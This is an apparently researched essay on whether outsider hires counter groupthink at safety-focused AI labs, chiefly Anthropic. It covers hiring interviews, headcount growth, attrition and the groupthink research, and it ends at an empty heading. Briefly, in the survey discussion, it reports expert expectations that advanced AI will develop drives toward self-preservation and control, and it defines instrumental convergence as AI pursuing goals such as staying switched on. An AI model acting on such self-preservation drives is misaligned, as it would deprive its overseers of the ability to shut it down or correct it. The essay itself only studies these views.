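# Whether outsider hires counter groupthink at safety-focused AI labs

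## What is the disagreement, and who counts as an outsider?

Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies that build the most capable AI systems began as small groups of people who knew one another and already feared what such systems might do. They looked for early colleagues who shared that fear. The companies have since hired thousands of people who came for other reasons or from other fields, and observers disagree about the effect. Some fear that the newcomers will weaken the caution that led to the companies' founding. Others think that a group with a single outlook is itself a hazard, and that engineers who have kept payment networks or cloud services running have habits that a research lab lacks. They often call this hazard groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions a group makes when its members' desire to agree overrides their appraisal of the alternatives.

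### The companies

A safety-focused lab is a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, and whose founders said one of its purposes was to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic fits this definition best and has left the most public evidence, so it is the main case. OpenAI, which started as a non-profit in 2015, is useful for comparison mostly in its early years. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up founded in 2010 and has been part of a very large corporation since Google bought it in 2014. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners in 2024, planned to stay small.

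All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI. According to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing*, they left in December 2020 after disputes over leadership and AI safety, and founded Anthropic the following month. The founders told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. OpenAI declined to comment, so this is only one side's account. The founders shared a former employer and a judgement about AI, but their training was mixed. Business Today counts a college dropout, three PhDs and a former reporter among them; Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a doctorate in biophysics, and his sister Daniela, the president, has a degree in English literature. These seven and the earliest employees make up the founding cohort, the people who set a lab's assumptions and its hiring criteria.

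### Two worries, three claims

The underlying worry about newcomers is that fewer employees will object when a lab compromises on safety. A safety-focused lab will sometimes have to delay a product or turn down a contract, and it depends on employees to enforce its written policies by complaining, refusing to do the work and threatening to leave. Suppose most employees have a prior AI-risk commitment: before joining, they believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing this should guide their work. They will revolt against an executive who wants to cut corners on safety and support one who wants to delay a product or turn down a contract for safety's sake. As people without the commitment come to outnumber them, both the resistance and the support weaken, even if nobody has changed their mind.

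Amodei seems to share some of this worry. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, and that Anthropic's culture interview includes a question about putting the mission before the share price. The report of his doubts rests on one unnamed source, but he said something similar in public when Anthropic was about to list on the stock market in November 2026. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, for the New York Times, that Amodei told investors the company had been "very disciplined" about rejecting technically talented people who did not fit its culture.

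Financial interest alone does not explain why newcomers would be less cautious than earlier employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, put the average employee's stake at more than $40 million at the offering price, but Weinberg found that people who had joined by the end of 2024 stood to gain the most. If money were enough to erode caution, it should erode theirs first. The worry about newcomers therefore also assumes that people with a prior commitment stay cautious despite the money. Weinberg mentions that some early employees signed a July 2026 petition urging the US government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development, which is consistent with that assumption. He does not say how many later hires signed, so the petition cannot show a difference between the two groups.

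The opposite worry is that members of a founding cohort share assumptions they never have to defend to one another. Anthropic rests on one such assumption, that the technology will keep developing whatever any single company does, so careful people had better be at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, added a research argument when he told Vox that safety work is "very, very bottlenecked" by access to frontier models, and the easiest way to be sure of access is to build them. Vox's reporter noted that the argument could look self-serving in a company that needs to raise billions. It may still be correct, but if it is wrong, nearly everyone in the founding cohort is wrong together, because the cohort is a monoculture, a group whose members share the same assumptions and so tend to make the same mistakes. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist quoted on the blog englundmacro under the title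 *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, went further and wrote that concern with existential risk had become "a kind of ideology" at the company, though this is her impression and she offers no measurement to support it.

Kaplan's answer to the danger of groupthink, as he told Vox, is that scientists need contact with "some external source of truth", which for him means testing the model. Tests can correct beliefs about how a model behaves, but they can't settle whether building Claude, Anthropic's model, was wise. Only events or other people can correct a mistaken belief about that, and events may come too late.

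Three claims are tangled up in these two worries, and they need separate tests because they concern different outcomes.

The dissent claim is that outsider hires improve a lab's decisions by questioning shared assumptions. A newcomer can improve decisions by disagreeing, which psychologists call authentic dissent when the person really holds the opposing view rather than arguing it because the chair asked them to. A newcomer can also improve decisions by knowing something colleagues don't. Researchers call a decision task a hidden profile when members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Weinberg tells of Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who came to Anthropic on a three-month fellowship in 2024 and found that the "bookish" young people in the lunchroom peppered him with questions about national security. They knew he had facts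 they lacked, but Weinberg doesn't report that any decision changed as a result. The claim fails if newcomers have nothing different to contribute, if they keep quiet, or if colleagues hear them out and carry on as before.

The dilution claim is that outsider hires make a lab less willing to give up speed or revenue for safety. Testing it requires measuring what a lab gives up, which is surprisingly hard to do from outside. Fore reports that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mills looked at one such case, in which Anthropic refused to give the US military unfettered use of its technology and lost government contracts. Its Claude app then rose to the top of the US app-store charts, so the refusal may have brought in as much revenue as it lost. A fair test would therefore use the losses that the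 decision-makers expected when they decided, which people outside the lab rarely learn.

The discipline claim is that engineers from mature industries bring reliability, security and operational habits that a research lab lacks. Of the three claims, it has the clearest outcomes, such as outages, break-ins and the time a team takes to recover from a failure. It also doesn't require the engineers to disagree with the founders, since an engineer can insist on tested backups whatever they think about superintelligence.

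All three can be true of the same company. Suppose a lab of 300 people hires 700 engineers and salespeople from cloud-computing firms. Outages fall by half. A newcomer who has dealt with theft by employees points out that the lab's plan for protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) assumes every thief will come from outside, and the lab corrects the plan. A year later, the leadership considers holding a model back for three months. Most of the people it consults have a target to meet and no particular view about catastrophe, and the model ships on time. The hires have made the lab more reliable and improved one decision, but they have also made it less willing to wait. Whether the lab is safer overall is a separate and harder question, because the answer depends on how much each change matters.

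Healthy dissent can be hard to distinguish from dilution of a lab's caution. Imagine a new hire who argues that the lab's threshold for delaying a release is too strict. She has corrected a shared error if the threshold really is too strict, but weakened the lab's caution if it is right. An observer with no independent view of the correct threshold cannot tell which happened. People who accept the founders' estimate of the risk will see dilution where sceptics see healthy disagreement, so part of the dispute about outsiders is a dispute about AI risk.

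### Three ways of being an outsider

People who argue about outsider hires often have different kinds of outsider in mind. Someone can be an outsider to the founding cohort by belief, profession or social network, and can be any one of these without the others. A machine-learning researcher who worked beside the founders for years but thinks their fears of an AI catastrophe are far-fetched is an outsider only by belief. A security engineer who already shared those fears, and got to know the founders through them, is an outsider only by profession. A researcher in the founders' own field who came to the same fears through reading, without knowing anyone who shared them, is an outsider only by network.

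The distinction matters because the three claims call for different people. The dilution claim is about belief, while the discipline claim is about profession, so the security engineer fully counts as an outsider for the second. A lab that hired only people like him could in principle gain the discipline without losing any caution. It would gain little dissent about its central assumptions, since he shares them, though he might well supply facts that nobody else at the lab has. Someone from outside the lab's social network may agree with every assumption and still find it easier to object, because no old friendships are at stake, or harder, because they have no allies.

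Who counts as an outsider depends on who founded the lab. Contrary Research quotes Amodei as saying in November 2024 that Anthropic had concentrated on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". A theoretical physicist would be an outsider at most software companies, but much less so at Anthropic, because co-founder Kaplan had spent fifteen years in that field.

A person's profession also doesn't show what they believe about AI risk. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists leaders who came from Netflix, Stripe and Instagram. Career histories like these are easy to find for almost any senior hire, but there is usually no record of what the person thought about AI catastrophe before joining. Amodei wrote in the post that Fore reports that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because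 it was known for some responsible practice. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even half right, many people who were outsiders by profession already shared the lab's beliefs when they joined. Beliefs also change after people join, through socialisation, the process by which newcomers take on an organisation's beliefs and habits.

Visible diversity is variety in what a stranger could see, such as age, sex or ethnicity. It is different from diversity of belief or training, which is variety in what people think is true and what they know how to do. Vox's reporter described an audience of engineers in their twenties and thirties with stickers on their laptops, and Kirchhoff's "bookish" is a similar description. Such remarks suggest that the people were alike in age and manner, but they are weak evidence about opinion, because a group can have either kind of diversity without the other.

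### How many newcomers there are

The best figures for Anthropic's size come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The newsletter writer thezvi, who read the October 2026 filing closely, found a headcount of about 5,300 at 30 September 2026. Weinberg took from the prospectus a figure of 940 for the end of 2024. For other dates there are only press reports. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of The Information, reported that the company grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Pasricha (2025), in *Anthropic*, gave more than 2,000 in November 2025, and Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gave roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025. Olson's column of 5 February 2026 gave roughly 2,000.

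| Date | Employees | Source | Least share of September 2026 staff who joined later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha | 98% |
| December 2023 | about 300 | Pasricha | 94% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | Weinberg, from the prospectus | 82% |
| End of 2025 | about 2,300 | Observer | 57% |
| 5 February 2026 | about 2,000 | Olson, copied by englundmacro | 62% |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | thezvi, from the prospectus | – |

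The last column is calculated from the headcounts. If 2,000 people worked at Anthropic in early February, at least 3,300 of the 5,300 there in September (62%) had joined since. The true share is higher if any of the original 2,000 left in that time.

By the February headcount, over 60% of the staff had been at the company for less than eight months. That headcount is probably too low, since two other reports put Anthropic at or above it some weeks earlier. Observer's figure of 2,300 would mean that 57% had joined within nine months. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, a data vendor's estimate, gives 3,134 for the end of 2025, which would lower the share to 41%. But it gives 1,341 for the end of 2024, where the prospectus has 940. Scaling the later estimate down by the same proportion gives about 2,200, close to Observer's figure. The safest claim, based on the prospectus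 alone, is that at least 82% of the staff arrived within 21 months.

Contrary Research reports that Anthropic deliberately held back hiring after growing from about 300 to 950 people in under a year, and quotes Amodei's maxim that "talent density beats talent mass". But the staff more than doubled in 2025 and more than doubled again in the first nine months of 2026. The kind of recruit also changed. Weinberg writes that Anthropic has sought people with more typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions, and that it told investors it planned to hire more salespeople.

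Even if newcomers made up most of Anthropic's staff, they would be far from holding most of the votes. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* explains that the seven founders together own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that four of them can decide an ordinary issue. Employees have special shares for certain questions, but thezvi notes that these votes are allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. Newcomers could therefore weaken Anthropic's caution only informally, through what they propose, build and fail to object to.

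No study has measured the effect of outsider hires inside an AI lab. Headcounts show how many people are new, but not what they believe or whether anyone listens to them. Before-and-after comparisons don't help much either, because so much else changed while the newcomers arrived. By Mint's figures, Anthropic's revenue went from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Thezvi reads the company's prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's readiness to pay for safety. That might be a sign of dilution, but the prospectus is written for investors, the founders still control the company, and commercial pressure could have produced the same text with the original staff. The research relevant to the three claims comes from other settings, including experimental groups, hospitals and charities, and findings about people with unfamiliar skills do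 not automatically apply to people with unfamiliar beliefs.

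## How alike are the people at safety-focused labs?

The worry about monoculture and the claim that newcomers bring dissent both depend on people at a safety-focused lab thinking alike. Newcomers can't question a shared assumption if there isn't one. Psychologists have a standard account of how organisations fill up with similar people, and enough is public about Anthropic to test it roughly.

### How similarity builds up

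The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the attraction-selection-attrition theory in *The People Make the Place* (1987). In his account, the founders' goals and temperament shape what an organisation does at first. People who like those goals are more likely to apply (attraction), managers choose the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and recruits who find that they don't fit tend to leave (attrition). The people who remain are more alike than the applicants were, and they choose the next recruits. Schneider thought this similarity helped a young organisation, because people who agree find it easy to cooperate, but he warned that the organisation could later fail to adapt when its surroundings changed.

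Modest preferences about where to work and whom to hire can add up to a very uniform staff. Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified to work at a lab, and 400 of them share its founders' fear of an AI catastrophe. Half of the 400 apply, but only 100 of the other 600 do. The lab hires 60 of the worried applicants (30%) and 15 of the unworried ones (15%). Within two years, six from each group have left. The worried were 40% of the qualified engineers, but they are 67% of the applicants, 80% of the hires and 86% of those still there after two years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Attrition adds the least in this example, although the unworried leave at four times the rate of the worried, so a lab could be very uniform even if hardly anyone left.

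Schneider wrote mainly about personality. Beliefs about AI might behave differently, since events change beliefs more easily than they change temperament. But a lab can sort people by belief more directly than by personality, because its leaders publish their views and interviewers can ask candidates whether they agree.

### What there is to disagree about

This kind of sorting requires qualified people to differ about AI risk, and they do. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed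 with both.

The answers clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Every link between beliefs in Field's map of the clusters had a correlation of at least 0.25. Even a correlation as weak as 0.25 matters for hiring. If an interviewer picks people who hold one of these beliefs much more strongly than average, those people will on average also hold the linked beliefs somewhat more strongly, even if the interviewer never asks about them.

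Field also compared the professions' average ratings on the five-point scale. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
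| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most likely to think the risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. An engineer from a mature industry might therefore doubt the founders' fears without resenting the safety work based on them. But both groups were tiny. Industry respondents made up 16% of the sample, or 18 people at most. Safety researchers made up 9%, which would be about ten people, though their averages are consistent with only seven. Most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship, with which Field is also affiliated. The two outlooks probably exist, but the size of the gap between professions is unknown. Opinions may also have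 changed a good deal since early 2025, given how much AI systems have improved.

Anthropic's founders believe that AI could be catastrophic and that working at the frontier can help reduce the danger. Many people accept the first belief but not the second. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", which is hard to reconcile with working at the frontier. Someone with that view would be an outsider by belief at Anthropic, even though they take the danger seriously.

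### Who wants to join

Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Fore found him describing this at a conference in 2024. He said that each recruit writes a list of reasons, and that after five such lists the rival "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes him as saying that other companies become more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

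This is some evidence that people join because of their beliefs, but people tend to give a new boss flattering reasons for joining. If the routine works as well as Amodei claims, this attraction should also weaken over time, because candidates who care about a practice have less reason to prefer Anthropic once rivals copy it.

Even people who worry about AI may join these labs for other reasons. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls hesitating in 2022 between Anthropic and a short contract with OpenAI's governance team. A co-founder told him that "serious people" in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov writes that he decided to join at that moment.

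In the early years, much of the labs' appeal came through friendships, many of them formed in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize AI risk. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal profile, traces Dario Amodei's interest in the movement to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela and joined Anthropic in 2025. The three shared a house in San Francisco where more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived over the years.

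A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *anthropic is not being consistently candid*, lists further ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give part of one's income to charity, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th. When the post appeared, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some formal power over Anthropic.

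According to Freedom Bunker, Dario Amodei has disowned the movement's label since Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, went to prison, and his sister says that it doesn't describe her either. The Forum post treats this as a lack of candour. It may be, though a person can share a movement's friends and many of its conclusions without wanting its name, particularly after a scandal. The name hardly matters for judging how alike people at the lab are. The shared house and the shared charities are good evidence that the founding cohort came from a narrow social network, but poor evidence about later hires, such as someone who joined the sales team in 2026.

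Anthropic's success has changed who wants to work there. In Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Heather Doshay of the venture firm SignalFire said that candidates named Anthropic as their dream company more often than any other, and she credited its mission and culture. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University suggested in the same article that people also want to work for whoever has the best model at the moment. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026) describes a personnel officer in London who received more than 1,000 connection requests after announcing on LinkedIn that she had joined Anthropic, and who had to ask applicants to stop calling her mobile. Some of them may have been afraid of AI, but a company valued at $965 billion can also attract people who aren't. Amodei's own doubts about why newer employees join also suggest that the applicants have changed.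 People probably selected themselves by belief more strongly in 2021 than they do now, which leaves more of the selection to interviewers.

### Who gets in

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but no full script, which could account for the difference. Candidates must also describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

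The stock question may be newer than the culture interview in which it is asked. Two former employees told Mills that the question was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei said in a video from about two years before Mills's report that Anthropic had held culture interviews "since day one". A later addition would make sense, because the question reveals little about a candidate until the stock is worth something. If the question was added later, Anthropic tightened its selection at about the time when money was becoming a stronger reason to apply.

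It is less clear how well the question works. Candidates can say they'd accept a loss without meaning it, and according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites, some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. A sensible coach would tell them what to say. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. That candidate may have been more honest than some who passed. Vendrov remembers a more demanding test from 2022, when a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. A binding pledge would be much better evidence of commitment than an answer in an interview.

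Huxiu reports that the culture interviewer, who can come from any department, holds a veto, and a low score means rejection even for a candidate who did well in every technical round. It also reports that interviewers ask for views on fundamental, large-scale risks, and that candidates who discuss only a product's surface risks rarely pass. Many experts would struggle with such questions, since 63% of those in Field's survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little beyond the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. An interviewer who wants to hear about risks of this kind will favour people who have already read about them, and those people tend to be more worried about AI.

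Huxiu also reports that reasoned criticism of the company raises a candidate's score considerably. An anonymous candidate's story in Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* seems to conflict with that. The candidate said that improvements to software infrastructure should benefit all developers, not just one company. By the candidate's account, the recruiter reacted strongly and suggested that Anthropic was one of the few organisations taking long-term AI risk seriously. Anthropic rejected the candidate, with advice to "reflect" and perhaps get in touch again later. Nobody has verified the story, and the candidate may not know the real reason for the rejection.

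Both reports could still be true. An interviewer might welcome an argument that Anthropic's release policy is too loose, because it assumes the danger is real, but react badly to somewho doubts that assumption. Hiring this way would produce a staff who argue constantly about methods but rarely about whether the company should exist. An outsider watching them would reasonably conclude that there was no monoculture.

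### Who leaves

The best-known figures on attrition come from SignalFire. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its percentage is based on roughly a hundred people, and its lead over DeepMind amounts to about two of them. The gap with OpenAI is too large to dismiss for that reason. But all these people joined before the hiring boom, so their retention doesn't show how well the thousands who came later fit in.

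SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Its researchers expected some of this, since DeepMind's team is larger and has been there longer. If some engineers moved because of safety, Anthropic is hiring people whom other labs lost for that reason. Jan Leike, for example, co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems and, as Observer notes, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. Moves like his make Anthropic's staff more alike and take a dissenting view out of OpenAI.

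According to another SignalFire figure, reported by Mint, Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. A company can raise this ratio by hiring faster, even if the same share of its staff leaves each year, so the ratio is a better measure of growth than of how well employees fit in.

Anthropic disclosed "regrettable attrition" of 1% over the twelve months to September 2026 in its IPO filing, according to Freedom Bunker, and it credits its culture. Employers usually call a departure regrettable if they wanted the person to stay, so the figure would leave out people Anthropic dismissed and people it was relieved to see resign. Someone who never accepted the company's assumptions may well belong to one of those groups. These departures matter most for Schneider's account, and the 1% figure is compatible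 with almost any number of them.

Even a low total would be hard to interpret. It might mean that interviewers had let in few misfits, or that misfits stayed for the money, which is plausible in the year before a huge share offering. More than half the staff had also been there for less than a year, so many may not have had time to discover that they didn't fit in.

Some people did leave over beliefs. Vendrov joined Anthropic after more than five years as a software engineer at Google. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* summarises his growing doubts about whether commercial work, such as automating customer support, served the mission, and whether the company's approach to safety would keep working as models grew. "I can't win any of the arguments," he recalls thinking. He resigned in April 2023, before any of his equity had vested. He says that he was a junior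 employee, that he is writing from memory, and that he remembers the emotional moments best.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned publicly in February 2026. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". If anything, he and Vendrov thought Anthropic was failing to live up to its worries about AI, and neither left because it worried too much. Departures like theirs would make the staff more uniform in supporting the founders' strategy, but no more worried about catastrophe.

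### What people inside describe

The fullest journalistic account of Anthropic's internal culture is Nitasha Tiku's November 2026 investigation for the Washington Post. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary, reports that she spoke to more than ten current and former employees. They believed they were working with outstanding colleagues on some of the world's most urgent problems, in a common mission to protect humanity. Tiku describes a company built on Amodei's conviction that AI will soon surpass human abilities. His views that the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips and that Claude might be conscious also circulate widely among the staff. Some people who had dealt with the company remarked on how often employees repeated his positions.

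Tiku's sources said that candidates for administrative and policy jobs also have the culture interview, and that one applicant had to read Amodei's essays on the good and bad futures AI might bring before attending. A recruiter reportedly told a rejected candidate that the interview tested readiness to join the "cult". The remark is second-hand and may have been a joke. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Znews. In passages reproduced in The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*, Tiku writes that employees think they "know what's best for the world", and a former employee told her that many of them therefore consider it responsible for the company to acquire more power.

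Ten or so people are a small sample of a company with 5,300 employees, and people who agree to talk to a reporter about their employer may be unusual. Some of the agreement is also no more worrying than nearly everyone at a cancer hospital thinking that cancer is important. The belief about acquiring power matters more, because it favours the believers and reasonable people outside the company reject it. If employees do treat it as obvious, an outsider might usefully question it. Tiku's interviews are a reason to suspect that employees do, but they can't show how many hold the belief or how many have thought about the objections.

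There are also signs of open argument. NDTV reports that Vendrov found leaders could be receptive to criticism. When the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, writes that Amodei has always discussed his thinking openly with employees on Slack, even after the company had grown very large. According to Znews, he also holds twice-monthly meetings, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", where he talks about AI and geopolitics and encourages discussion. This openness could produce more dissent, because it gives employees something to disagree with, or more agreement, because it makes his views easy to learn.

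Outsiders probably see less disagreement than there is. A former employee told the Post that Anthropic had investigated a leak of Amodei's views on Middle Eastern funding and fired the person it identified as the source. Amodei also had to apologise after a memo in which he attacked OpenAI and President Trump leaked in March 2026. Employees can praise the company freely in public, but they have good reason to keep their objections internal.

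The senior hires from consumer technology are the most visible evidence of variety. Observer lists Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, who became chief product officer in 2024, and Rahul Patil, who came from Stripe in October 2025. Patil, who had also worked at Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle, replaced co-founder Sam McCandlish as chief technology officer and now runs the whole engineering organisation. Both jobs are powerful, so it is difficult to argue that Anthropic keeps outsiders by profession at the margins. But if every candidate has the culture interview, Krieger and Patil presumably passed it too. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, had also worked at Stripe, so the new hires' background was not entirely foreign to the founding group.

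Anthropic's staff therefore probably vary a good deal by profession and much less by belief. This is an inference from how Anthropic recruits, since nobody appears to have published a survey of lab employees' beliefs that separates them by when they joined or what they did before. Field's nine statements would be a reasonable basis for one, with added questions about whether a careful company should build frontier AI at all. Employees would have to answer anonymously, ideally in their first week and again a year or two later, so that researchers could tell who agreed with the lab when they joined and who came to agree later. If the recruits of 2026 turned out to think like Field's respondents from industry, Anthropic would have the variety of opinion that the dissent claim depends on, and the people who fear dilution would have their first hard evidence.

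## Do like-minded groups make worse decisions?

People at Anthropic probably agree with one another about AI much more than experts in general do, but that is a problem only if agreement makes their decisions worse. Most people who believe this are thinking of Janis's theory of groupthink. The theory is less well supported than its fame suggests, and the parts that have held up best are more about how a leader runs a discussion than how similar the participants are. There is stronger evidence that groups neglect facts that only one member knows, and that discussion among people who already agree makes their opinions more extreme.

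### Janis's model

Janis based his theory mainly on cases from American foreign policy. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research that followed, lists the four disasters he began with: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, Truman's decision to push into North Korea, Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion, and Johnson's escalation in Vietnam. Janis compared them with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example.

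In the groupthink model, certain conditions lead a group to seek agreement too early, and this produces recognisable symptoms. A group with these symptoms tends to decide carelessly, which makes a bad outcome more likely.

| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group; isolation from outside advice; a leader who pushes a preferred option; no methodical way of deciding; members with the same ideology; stress from an outside threat; low self-esteem |
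| Symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalisations; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; an illusion that everyone agrees; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects in the decision | Considering too few options; considering too few objectives; not re-examining the preferred option; not re-examining rejected options; searching poorly for information; reading it selectively; making no contingency plans |

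The first version of Janis's theory of groupthink did not include similarity of belief as a condition. According to Esser, Janis inferred it from Watergate and added it in 1982, ten years after his first book on the subject. Janis thought the most important condition was cohesion, meaning how close-knit the group is.

### How the theory has fared

Janis relied on case studies. Ramon Aldag, one of the main critics of groupthink theory, wrote in The Psychologist that Janis apparently found experiments and surveys sterile and artificial. Case studies are a good source of ideas, but a researcher who knows that a decision ended in disaster can usually find signs of a bad process.

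In *Assessing political group dynamics*, the most rigorous study of historical cases, Tetlock et al. (1992) examined Janis's seven decisions and three others. They used books and articles about each decision to compare the group with idealized descriptions of groupthink and careful deliberation. According to Esser, they agreed with Janis about all seven. They also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's proposed causal chain. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted premature agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink and defective decisions. Cohesion and outside stress were only weakly linked to premature agreement.

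This is partial support at best. Those books were also written after the outcome of each case was known. And in Janis's model, "structure and procedures" covers isolation, a pushy leader, uniform ideology and the lack of a method for deciding, so a strong result for the whole category doesn't show how much uniform ideology contributed.

McCauley's 1989 reanalysis, which Esser also describes, separated cohesion from uniformity of belief. He split the missile crisis into two decisions, which gave him eight cases. All eight groups were cohesive but only six showed groupthink, so cohesion could not explain the difference. The best predictors of groupthink were isolation, a leader who promoted one option, and uniformity of belief. This is the most direct evidence in the groupthink literature that uniformity of belief matters, but it comes from only eight cases. None of the laboratory studies in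 Esser's review tested it.

Researchers have tested cohesion in the laboratory much more often. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) combined the results of nine studies, by Esser's count, and found no significant overall effect on the quality of decisions. Cohesive groups did decide worse when they were larger or had a directive leader. Cohesion did more harm when it came from members liking one another than when it came from commitment to the task or pride in the group. Anthropic's founding cohort had both kinds of cohesion, since several were friends and housemates as well as colleagues with a mission. Most later employees share at most the mission, which seems to be the less harmful kind.

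Evidence from real companies is thinner. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, asked 108 employees in 30 corporate teams to recall a recent crisis and rate how their team had behaved and coped. Pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship correlated with defective decisions (0.44), as Janis predicted. But teams that felt moral, unanimous and invulnerable reported better performance (0.47). Choi and Kim call this tentative, because they separated the two sets of symptoms only after seeing the data, and their scale for the second set was unreliable. The performance ratings also came from the teams themselves, and a team that feels invulnerable will probably think it did well. Choi and Kim compared ratings from different members of each team, but this helps only a little, since teammates can share an illusion.

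There is also some evidence for the last link, that a careless process leads to bad outcomes. Esser describes a study by Herek, Janis and Huth of 19 international crises, in which decisions with more defects in the process turned out worse for the United States. But Tetlock and Peterson et al. found two military rescues, of the ship *Mayaguez* and of the American hostages in Iran, that had embarrassing results even though the planners had been fairly careful. Nearly forty years after Janis began, Rose judged in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011) that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. So nobody can say with confidence that a lab will suffer from groupthink just because its staff are like-minded.

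### Why the leader matters more than closeness

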